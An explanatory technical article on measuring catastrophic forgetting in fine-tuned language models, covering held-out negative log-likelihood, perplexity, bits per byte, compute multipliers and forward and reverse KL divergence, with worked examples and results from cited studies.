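# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models: measuring it with held-out likelihood and KL divergence

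## Next-token prediction, fine-tuning and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning that can occur when a neural network trains on new material. Developers first train a language model on general text, then fine-tune it in shorter rounds to follow instructions, do mathematics or write a particular kind of code. Fine-tuning changes the same weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) that the first round set, so the model often becomes worse at text and tasks outside the new data.

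Two measures of this damage need no test questions. One is the rise in the model's prediction error on ordinary text, and the other is KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. Both are calculated from the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes and generates. It is often a whole common word, but it can also be a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Many developers choose the tokens by byte-pair encoding. The version in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture slides starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

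Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the opening "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Their logits give these values:

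| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.51 |

The last column is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. At each position, only the row for that token counts, so the NLL is 0.81 if the text continues with "all" and 2.51 if it continues with "that". The NLL is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

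Softmax also makes each token's probability depend on every logit. If further training lowers the logit of "all" from 1.2 to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the NLL of "all" rises by 0.67 nats and the NLL of each of the other three words falls by 0.33. The change therefore looks like damage only when the next word in the text is "all".

For a longer text, researchers average the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over all tokens. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.02 have NLLs of 0.69, 0.11, 1.39 and 3.91, a mean of 1.52. The token with probability 0.02 accounts for almost two thirds of the total.

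Papers often call the NLL cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy between a target distribution q and a model's distribution p is −Σ q(w) ln p(w). In ordinary training, q puts all its weight on the token that came next, so the sum reduces to the NLL. Some measures of forgetting instead use another model's full distribution as the target.

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL. For the four tokens above it is about 4.6, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 4.6 options. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because the tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. This matters a good deal for comparisons between model families, but little for comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, as long as its tokenizer stays fixed.

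The natural logarithm gives results in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A rise of 0.1 nats in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, for example from 5 to 5.5 or from 20 to 22.1. The same rise in loss therefore produces a larger change in raw perplexity on harder text, so differences in nats are easier to compare.

### Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning

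In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large corpus, mostly web pages, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the mean cross-entropy. At every position, the model receives the true preceding text rather than its own earlier predictions. Jurafsky and Martin report 156 billion tokens for C4 and three trillion for Dolma, both public corpora.

Continued pretraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text, as if the new corpus were added to the end of the old one. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) classifies the Math and Coder versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, as continued pretraining. The Instruct versions, which answer users, fall under post-training, a loose name for the instruction and preference stages.

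Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict target texts, usually responses to instructions, token by token. The loss is again cross-entropy, and developers typically exclude the user's prompt from it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the resulting model may therefore be unable to generate realistic prompts.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This is called on-policy training because the model trains on text it generated itself. SFT usually trains the model on text from other sources, some of which it would rarely have produced. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from preferences,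 but its standard form uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of sampling new ones during training.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits which weights train and can be used with any of these objectives. It freezes each original weight matrix W, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model's behaviour can still change on any input, because the added product acts on all of them. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) used LoRA and still found declines in safety and in reasoning benchmark scores.

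The base model, p0, is the model just before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model, p, is the same model after it. Here, a base model may already have been instruction-tuned, although many papers use the term only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

### From addition facts to language models

The problem is much older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials the figure was 1%, and by 15 trials the network answered none of the old sums correctly. People who learn a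 second list of word pairs forget the first gradually, so the result was a problem for using such networks as models of human memory.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks trained on items one after another. With more learning, the networks also did not steadily improve at distinguishing those items from new ones, and sometimes got worse.

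French attributes forgetting to the network's use of a single set of shared weights for everything it learns. Sharing weights lets the network generalise, but it also means that training on new patterns can move the weights to a point that no longer suits the old ones. He also describes two early findings relevant to language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. Relearning was often very quick, so a failed test did not prove that the knowledge was gone, though later work found deeper losses as well. McRae and Hetherington showed that interference could disappear if the network first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain. Pretraining on text is at least loosely similar, which gives some reason to expect milder forgetting in a language model than in the addition network.

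Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, made an early test on models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks in a fixed order: text simplification, empathetic dialogue, question writing, explanation and headline writing. The model had no access to the data of earlier tasks. Their forgetting score is the percentage drop from the initial benchmark result, averaged over the five stages. For BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned multilingual model, the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, were:

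| BLOOMZ size | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after all five tasks (%) | Forgetting score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Luo and colleagues' claim that larger models forget more. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and every model ended close to that. The largest model had the most room to drop because it started with the highest score, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The smallest started so close to 25% that MMLU could measure almost no forgetting in it.

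In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used pipelines and, contrary to earlier evidence, less of it in larger models. In the 2023 experiments, Luo and colleagues trained models on five narrow tasks in sequence, a harsher regime than most developers use. Even there, mixing in 10,000 general instruction examples reduced forgetting. On the humanities part of MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 34.7% to 26.8% after training on the tasks alone, but only to 30% with the added examples.

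### Why benchmarks are not enough

McCloskey and Cohen could list everything their network had learned, but nobody can do this for a language model pretrained to predict nearly any text. Marek and colleagues note that forgetting may now affect broad capabilities, that the boundaries between tasks are weak, and that the pretraining data of most open-weight models is not public. It is therefore often impossible to retest a model on its original training data.

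A benchmark covers a small part of what could be lost, and its average can hide changes even there. If a model loses 100 answers out of 1,000 and gains 100 others, its score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues argue that learning one US president's name does not make up for forgetting another's, so they count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. Guessing complicates this count, because two models that guess independently on two-option questions will show a right-to-wrong change on a quarter of them, whatever they know. Output format can complicate it too. Harmon and colleagues saw coding models answer a plain question about a president and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract.

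Likelihood avoids some of these difficulties. Every token of a text gets a graded score, and there is no prompt to design or answer to parse. Likelihood also shows a drop in the probability of a correct word before the model's top choice changes. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting by the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, separately for each domain of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) defines forgetting as the loss on the original corpus after fine-tuning minus the loss before it. However, a mean loss does not show which ability is behind a change, or whether the model has lost that ability or only become less likely to use it.

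Other researchers measure drift, which is any change in the model's output distribution, harmful or not. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* measures the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy against the base model's predictions, on the grounds that the usual loss metrics may be inadequate.

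Both approaches need text, and when the original data is missing, researchers use public web text or text generated by the model. Marek and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters only the marker that begins a document. It generated the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python script, all plausible samples of its training data.

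### Held-out and out-of-distribution text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) text usually means text unlike the data a model learned from. For example, *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* treats three other corpora as out-of-distribution for a model pretrained on OpenWebText, a web corpus.

After fine-tuning, what counts as out-of-distribution is judged against the fine-tuning data. For a model fine-tuned on legal contracts, an ordinary news article is out-of-distribution, although the model may have read millions of them in pretraining. *TurtleAI* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to write programs that draw pictures, then tested them on general programming benchmarks, which it classed as out-of-domain. These benchmarks were unfamiliar only in relation to the drawing programs. Scores dropped clearly, and more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 72-billion-parameter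 one.

Held-out text is text that was not used to fine-tune the model or to choose the fine-tuning settings. If a developer picks the learning rate by watching the loss on a sample of web pages, that sample is no longer held out, and its loss will probably rise less than the loss on fresh pages.

A text that appeared in pretraining can still be used to measure forgetting. Yang's test documents come from a web corpus that was part of the pretraining mix for OLMo-2, one of the model families compared, while nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen2.5 was trained on them. However, a base model may predict a document unusually well because it has partly memorised it, and some of the later rise in NLL could then come from losing those memorised passages. Testing on text written after the base model's pretraining ended would help separate this effect from a broader decline in prediction.

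## The rise in negative log-likelihood on held-out text

The most direct measure of forgetting is a subtraction: the loss on held-out text after fine-tuning, minus the loss on the same text before. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, average this difference over several corpora:

forgetting = (1/|E|) Σ [L_after(d) − L_base(d)].

Here E is the set of held-out corpora, the sum runs over every corpus d in E, and L is the mean NLL per token. A positive result means the fine-tuned model predicts the text worse than the base model. Han and colleagues measure learning as the fall in loss on new data, so forgetting and learning have the same unit.

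Qwen2.5-0.5B was further pretrained on 40 million tokens from one new domain at a time. Loss on the other domains rose by 0.026 nats after mathematics, 0.181 after code and 0.626 after Korean. These figures are not directly comparable, because the learning rates and the corpora in E differed. The formula doesn't specify which text to use, how to feed it to the models, or how to average the results.

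### Choosing the text

The test corpora should cover text the base model could already predict and exclude the fine-tuning domain, because improvement there would offset losses elsewhere. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues test on English and code after training on Korean or mathematics, on English and mathematics after training on code, and on all three after instruction tuning. The choice of corpora affects the measured rise. For Pythia-1.4B, a research model with public training data, the rise after Korean training is 0.47 nats on English and code but 0.51 on a wider set.

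The choice of text can affect loss more than the training settings do. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares four fine-tuning datasets and finds that the choice of dataset explains 69–88% of the variance in how much loss improves over the baseline, while batch size and learning rate explain almost none. This result is about learning rather than forgetting, but it is a good reason to compare rises in negative log-likelihood only on the same text.

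An average over a large corpus can also hide what happens to its parts. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divide 16 sources of English and code into 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages. They aim for at least 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source, a compromise between computation and sampling noise. One of their models had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one source and 391,171 on arXiv papers from another (about 2.6 and 12.9 nats per token). They warn that such gaps can come from how each source's text was processed rather than from the writing itself. A domain with such a high perplexity can dominate an average, so it helps to look at each domain before combining them.

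Overlap between the fine-tuning data and the test text also makes forgetting look smaller, because training on a test passage lowers the loss measured after fine-tuning. Magnusson and colleagues drop any pretraining document that shares a paragraph of at least 13 tokens with their test set. A study of forgetting needs the same filter on its fine-tuning data.

### Scoring both models on identical tokens

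Yang feeds both models token ids from the base model's tokenizer. Developers often add tokens during post-training, for example to mark the end of a user's turn, and a changed tokenizer could split the same sentence differently. The two models would then be predicting different tokens, so their mean negative log-likelihoods would not be directly comparable.

Added tokens cause a second difficulty even when they never appear in the text. Whatever probability a chat model gives to an end-of-turn marker comes out of the probability of ordinary words. Yang removes special and added tokens from the softmax for both models and rescales the rest. If a model gives the excluded tokens a total probability m, then

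NLL over the remaining vocabulary = full NLL + ln(1 − m).

A model that assigns 5% probability to an end-of-turn marker in the middle of a news article therefore has a full NLL about 0.05 nats higher than its rescaled NLL. The rescaled NLL is the better measure of how well the model ranks ordinary words, but stopping too early is a real error in practice, so the full NLL better measures how well the model would continue the article.

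Both models also need the same context. Yang cuts each document to 2,047 tokens, puts a beginning-of-text marker in front (or an end-of-text marker if the model has no other), and scores documents separately. Magnusson and colleagues also score documents separately, but split long ones into non-overlapping chunks. The first tokens of every chunk therefore have almost no context, which inflates their loss.

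A sliding window reduces this problem by feeding earlier text in again as context and scoring only the new tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* recommends moving the window several tokens at a time, since moving it by one requires a separate model pass for every token. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of 1,024 tokens and moves it by 512, so every scored token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context.

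They used this method to test Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct after training on medical exam questions. Perplexity on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, rose from 13.15 to 15.47 with LoRA and to 18.91 with full fine-tuning. The natural logarithm of the ratio of new to original perplexity gives the rise in average negative log-likelihood, which was 0.16 nats with LoRA and 0.36 with full fine-tuning.

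### Averages and intervals

If loss rises by 1 nat per token on a 100-token document and by 0.1 nats per token on a 1,900-token document, the average rise is 0.145 nats over tokens but 0.55 nats over documents. Yang weights by token, so long documents count for more. Han and colleagues weight each corpus equally, whatever its length. Both weightings are valid, but an average is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say which weighting it uses. A few tokens with very large changes can also account for much of either average.

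Uncertainty comes next. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) recommends the paired bootstrap for comparing two systems. Applied to forgetting, it works like this:

1. Draw documents from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many documents as the original.
2. Compute the mean loss of both models on that sample, and subtract.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

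Pairing helps because a difficult document raises the loss of both models, and subtracting one loss from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. Yang draws 2,000 samples, keeping each document's token count and both losses together.

Resampling documents rather than tokens matters because tokens from one document share a topic and a style, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, intervals grew by 11–27% when the resampling kept related comparisons together. A document contains hundreds of related tokens, so the difference could well be larger here.

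The interval covers only the choice of test documents, but retraining with another random seed would also change the result. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, perplexity after full fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 0.215 across seeds, or about 0.01 nats. With a million tokens of text, even a rise far too small to matter can be statistically significant.

### Fourteen pairs of released models

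Yang applied this procedure to 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, scoring at least a million tokens of web text per tokenizer. The pairs come from Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 (a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM2 (small models from Hugging Face). In the table, the perplexity ratio is the exponential of the NLL rise.

| Base model | Fine-tuned version | NLL rise (nats) | Perplexity ratio | Recovered by bias and temperature (%) |
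|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | SFT | 0.228 | 1.26 | 8.9 |
| OLMo-2 1B | DPO | 0.419 | 1.52 | 23.4 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Instruct | 0.423 | 1.53 | 23.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | SFT | 0.165 | 1.18 | 17.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | DPO | 0.329 | 1.39 | 33.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Instruct | 0.354 | 1.42 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruct | 0.050 | 1.05 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Coder | 0.135 | 1.14 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math | 0.485 | 1.62 | 1.3 |
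| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instruct | 0.028 | 1.03 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Coder | 0.127 | 1.14 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Math | 0.796 | 2.22 | 1.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Instruct | 0.114 | 1.12 | 3.6 |
| OLMo-2 1B, late in pretraining | End of pretraining | 0.012 | 1.01 | −0.5 |

Every version predicts the web text worse than its base, but the size of the rise varies widely. Perplexity is 62% higher than the base model's for Qwen2.5 7B Math and 5% higher for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. As the last row shows, loss on this sample rose by 0.012 nats between a late checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B and the end of its own pretraining, so the 0.028-nat rise for Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct is small.

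OLMo-2's developers released a model after each stage of post-training, so the rise can be measured stage by stage. At 7 billion parameters, SFT adds 0.165 nats, DPO adds another 0.164, and the last stage, which uses RL, adds 0.025. At 1 billion parameters, the increases are 0.228, 0.191 and 0.004. The stages used different data and different amounts of training, so the smaller increase in the last stage may not be due to RL itself.

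The rise is not consistently related to model size within a family either. Negative log-likelihood rose more in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than in the 7-billion one after fine-tuning on mathematics, but slightly less after code and less after instruction tuning. Yang treats the whole comparison as exploratory because it uses one sample of web text and pairs that share a base model are not independent.

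### How much a fixed correction recovers

Some of this rise could come from a uniform shift in the output rather than from anything the model has lost. Fine-tuning on chat answers might make certain words more probable everywhere, or make every prediction too confident. Yang tested for such shifts by adjusting the final softmax:

p(v | x) = exp(z_v(x)/T + b_v) / Σ exp(z_u(x)/T + b_u).

Here z_v(x) is the logit of token v after the text x, and b_v is a bonus or penalty for that token. The temperature T divides all the logits, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution, moving probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. Both b_v and T are the same in every context, so adjusting them cannot restore a forgotten fact.

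Yang fitted the biases on a second sample of at least a million tokens. For each token, the procedure divides how often it occurs by the average probability the model gives it, then adds the logarithm of the result to the token's bias. It repeats this up to 20 times and keeps the biases that perform best on a separate set of documents. Biases for the whole vocabulary did not help any of the released models, so Yang allowed them only for the 4,096 most frequent tokens.

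A correction fitted to one kind of web text can improve any model on that text, including a base model that has forgotten nothing. Yang therefore fits a correction to each base model too, and computes

recovered share = 1 − (gap after both corrections / original gap).

Suppose the base model's loss is 2.50 nats and the fine-tuned model's is 2.80, and the corrections bring them to 2.48 and 2.70. The fine-tuned model's loss fell by 0.10 nats, a third of the original 0.30 gap. But the base model's loss also fell by 0.02, so only the difference of 0.08, or 27% of the gap, counts as recovered forgetting. In one of Yang's simulations, subtracting the base model's improvement lowered the share from 47% to 30%.

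Biases alone recovered less than 10% of the rise in every pair. With temperature added, the best result was 35.9%, for OLMo-2 7B Instruct, which is about 0.13 of its 0.354 nats and leaves 0.23 unexplained. The best temperatures for the OLMo-2 post-trained models and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct were between 1.08 and 1.28, which means these models were somewhat too confident on web text. The best temperatures for the base models stayed within about 1% of 1. The correction recovered practically nothing for the Coder models and about 1% for the Math models, so a uniform shift of this kind explains very little of why the Math models were so much worse at web text.

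The 36% should not be read as the part of OLMo-2's forgetting that is only miscalibration, because the correction can also reduce the loss when the underlying predictions are damaged. In one simulation, Yang added random noise to the output weights of a toy model, with no uniform bias or change of temperature, and the same type of correction still recovered 29% of the damage. This is probably because random errors spread the logits apart and make the model confident in the wrong tokens. Raising the temperature shrinks every difference between logits, including the false ones, so it makes the errors smaller without removing them.

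The 29% comes from one noise level and a vocabulary of 400 tokens, all with adjustable biases, so it is not a threshold for real models. It does show that a sizeable recovery is possible even when the damage is diffuse. When Yang planted a real uniform bias or doubled all the logits, the method recovered over 90%, so it works when the cause is simple.

A small recovered share is also limited evidence. Some of the bias fits stopped at the 20-step cap, and Yang never fitted temperature alone, so a better correction of the same kind might recover more. Changing the prompt might also restore predictions that no fixed correction can recover.

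### What a rise can hide or mimic

Overconfidence raises the NLL without necessarily making answers worse, and it is common after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, accuracy improved by 3.7%, while calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, grew by 13.1%. *BaseCal* (2026) also finds overconfidence after post-training, for example in OLMo-2. Both findings fit the temperatures above 1 in Yang's results.

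The effect of a missing chat format is harder to assess. Post-training for instruction-tuned models uses mostly conversations, so these models may predict the wrong kind of text when given a bare web page. Marek and colleagues describe an example from their small models, which were trained with a special opening token for each corpus. Replacing that token with a generic one would raise the measured loss even if the model had forgotten nothing, because the opening token would no longer identify the corpus.

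For long documents, though, this effect should be small. If a model gives only a 1% chance to the next document being an ordinary web page, but still predicts web pages as well as ever and updates correctly on each token, its probability for the whole document is at least 1% of what it would be if the format were given. The extra loss is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats in total. Over 1,000 tokens that is less than 0.005 nats per token, compared with 0.35 for OLMo-2 7B Instruct. Real models may not update so well. Plotting the rise against position in the document would be one way to check. A pure format effect should fade after the opening, whereas a rise that persists to the last token needs another explanation.

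Memorised pretraining text also makes model families harder to compare. Yang's web corpus, DCLM, is a listed pretraining source for both SmolLM2 and OLMo-2, so part of their difference from Qwen2.5 could come from forgetting passages that only some of the base models had memorised.

An average can also hide forgetting. If loss rises by 0.3 nats on code and falls by 0.2 on English, the mean over the two corpora rises by only 0.05. Reporting the loss on each corpus along with the mean avoids this problem. Even on a single corpus, though, perplexity can stay the same while a skill gets worse. Gupta and colleagues tested a method that adds a table of stored vectors to the model and, at each step, trains only the rows that the current batch uses most. One version left WikiText perplexity at 13.14, against 13.15 for the base model, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from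 25.6% to 22.3%. The estimate of this drop is not very precise, because the test used 1,000 questions and the standard deviation across seeds was 1.8 points.

Different tokenizers affect an NLL rise just as they affect perplexity: with longer tokens, the same damage per page shows up as a larger rise per token. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) computes as

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (mean NLL in nats / ln 2).

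A rise of 0.1 nats per token equals 0.036 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, and 0.048 if they average three. Converting from tokens to bytes can change a conclusion. Han and colleagues found that OLMo-2-1B's loss per token looked similar on Korean and English, at 2.59 and 2.46 nats, but its loss per byte was 1.93 times as high on Korean, the highest ratio among the four model families they tested.

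Bits per byte does not remove every effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated the scores of untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, bits per byte favoured a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, though a fair measure would rate all the models equally because none has learned anything. The tokenizer should have less effect on the difference between scores before and after fine-tuning, because any advantage it gives both models cancels out.

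Dividing loss by bytes causes a separate problem when comparing languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin character takes one. The loss per byte therefore looks smaller on Khmer, regardless of the model's ability in the language.

### Expressing a rise as lost pretraining

A rise of 0.05 nats is hard for most people to interpret and sounds negligible, so Marek and colleagues report how much pretraining the rise undoes, expressed as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 90% means that the fine-tuned model has the same loss on pretraining text as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

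The calculation requires a curve of loss against the amount of pretraining, built from models trained for different lengths. The point on that curve that matches the fine-tuned model's loss gives the equivalent amount of pretraining. In an invented example, a base model has a loss of 2.2 nats, of which 0.5 would disappear with unlimited data. This reducible part shrinks with the number of pretraining tokens D in proportion to D^−0.3. A rise of 0.05 nats increases it by 10%, from 0.50 to 0.55. The equivalent amount of pretraining is then 1.1^(−1/0.3), or about 73% of the original, so this small rise has undone the benefit of more than a quarter of the tokens.

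How much pretraining compute a given rise in loss wastes depends on where the base model sits on its curve of loss against training tokens. If longer pretraining had already cut the reducible part of the loss to 0.2 nats, the same rise of 0.05 nats would leave the model equivalent to one trained on only 48% of the tokens. The curve is flatter there, so each reduction in loss requires far more data.

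Researchers usually have only a few points on the curve of loss against compute, so their estimates depend on how they interpolate between those points. *LeRoPE* (2026), which uses compute multipliers to compare model designs, notes that straight lines between distant points overestimate the compute needed to reach a given loss, because the true curve lies below them. It reduces the error by interpolating in the logarithm of compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) takes logarithms of both compute and loss. In a measurement of forgetting, an overestimate makes the fine-tuned model appear to have kept more of its pretraining than it has.

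A multiplier of 98% may reflect only random variation between training runs. According to the same work on optimizers, final loss differs by about 0.1% between identical runs. At a loss of 2.2 nats that is 0.0022 nats, which on the invented curve corresponds to about 1.5% of the pretraining tokens, or 3.5% for the model with longer pretraining.

Marek and colleagues could build such curves because they pretrained their own small models, most with no more than 46 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 or OLMo-2, an outsider would need comparable models that the developers had trained for different lengths. Intermediate checkpoints are an imperfect substitute because their learning rate has not yet fully decayed. The equivalence also holds only for the average loss. A model with less pretraining is somewhat worse at nearly everything, while a fine-tuned model with the same loss may have kept most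 of its abilities but become much worse at a few.

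## KL divergence from the base model

The NLL rise depends only on the probabilities given to the token that came next at each position, so two models can have the same mean loss on a page while their predictions differ at most positions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token, so it can be computed without knowing which token came next. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

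### Forward and reverse KL at one position

Suppose the base model p0 and the fine-tuned model p have both read the same preceding text. Then

forward KL = KL(p0 || p) = Σ p0(w) ln(p0(w) / p(w))

reverse KL = KL(p || p0) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / p0(w)),

where both sums run over every token w in the vocabulary. The term ln(p0(w) / p(w)) is the rise in NLL if w comes next. Forward KL is therefore the average rise when the base model picks the next token, and reverse KL is the average fall when the fine-tuned model picks it.

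In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", lowering the logit of "all" by 1 raised the NLL of "all" by 0.67 nats and lowered the NLL of each of the other three words by 0.33. The base model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so forward KL is 0.44 × 0.67 − 0.56 × 0.33, or about 0.11 nats. The fine-tuned model gives "all" a probability of only 0.23, and reverse KL is about 0.10 nats.

The two directions differ much more when one of the models almost rules out a token:

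| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top row, the fine-tuned model has nearly stopped giving an answer that the base model gave half the time. Forward KL grows without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero, while reverse KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). In the bottom row, the fine-tuned model has become more likely to give an answer that the base model rarely gave, and reverse KL is larger. Forward KL is therefore the more natural choice for measuring forgetting.

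"Forward KL" has a second meaning in this literature. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses it for the objective of supervised fine-tuning, the divergence from the new data's distribution to the model. In its simplified setting, the model is a mixture of an old component and a new one, and the objective reaches zero when the old component has no weight. Total forgetting therefore minimizes forward KL in that sense but makes it large in the sense used here.

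### From tokens to whole texts

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the log ratio between two models is a sum over positions. Averaging that sum over texts written by the base model gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(p0 || p) over texts = E[ Σ KL(p0(· | y before t) || p(· | y before t)) ].

The sum runs over every position t in a text y, and E is the average over texts sampled from the base model. For reverse KL, the two models swap places and the texts come from the fine-tuned model. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives the same rule as a sum over all possible openings of a text, each weighted by the first model's probability of producing it.

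Token-level KL averaged over Wikipedia articles is useful, but it is not the KL between the two models' distributions over texts, because neither model generated the articles. Totals also depend on length, so a KL of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens. Amini and colleagues report 6.76 nats between a GPT-2 model of movie reviews and its fine-tuned version, but that figure covers whole continuations and is not directly comparable to the much smaller per-token rises in the previous section.

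### The choice of text

The direction of the KL divergence and the text used to compute it are separate choices, and papers do not always state both. Marek and colleagues compute forward KL, either on pretraining data or on text that the base model generated. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) fine-tunes models on the invented word "blorked". It also uses old text (sentences from Wikipedia and a corpus of books), but computes reverse KL, which puts the fine-tuned model first. *TMS* (2026) uses reverse KL on held-out evaluation prompts to bound how far scores can change.

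KL on the new task's data measures change where the developer wanted the model to change. Its relation to forgetting is less certain. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a positive correlation between this KL and forgetting on one dataset and a mostly negative correlation on another. KL on old text is closer to what most people mean by forgetting.

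Text sampled from the fine-tuned model has a different weakness, because it covers only what that model still writes. If fine-tuning has nearly stopped a model from writing French, its unprompted samples will contain almost no French, so worse predictions on French will hardly affect the average. Samples from the base model would still contain French.

### The choice of positions

The choice of token positions at which KL is measured can change the result by two orders of magnitude. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that can write out its reasoning in a "thinking block" before it replies. The system prompt contained a password that the model had to keep secret. One training method directly lowered the probability of leaking the password. The other, forecastability training, made the worst leak easier to predict from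 a small test. To see how much each method had changed the model in other ways, they measured KL from the original model at a single token, on the opening messages of 256 ordinary conversations.

| Position | KL after forecastability training (nats) | KL after direct training (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, which opens the thinking block | 0.0064 | 0.95 | 149 |
| First token of the reply, with thinking turned off | 1.35 | 2.44 | 1.8 |

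At the first generated token, the original model gives 99.9% of the probability to the marker that opens the thinking block. KL at that token mostly measures whether the fine-tuned model still opens the block. At the first token of a reply, many openings are plausible, so fine-tuning can change much more.

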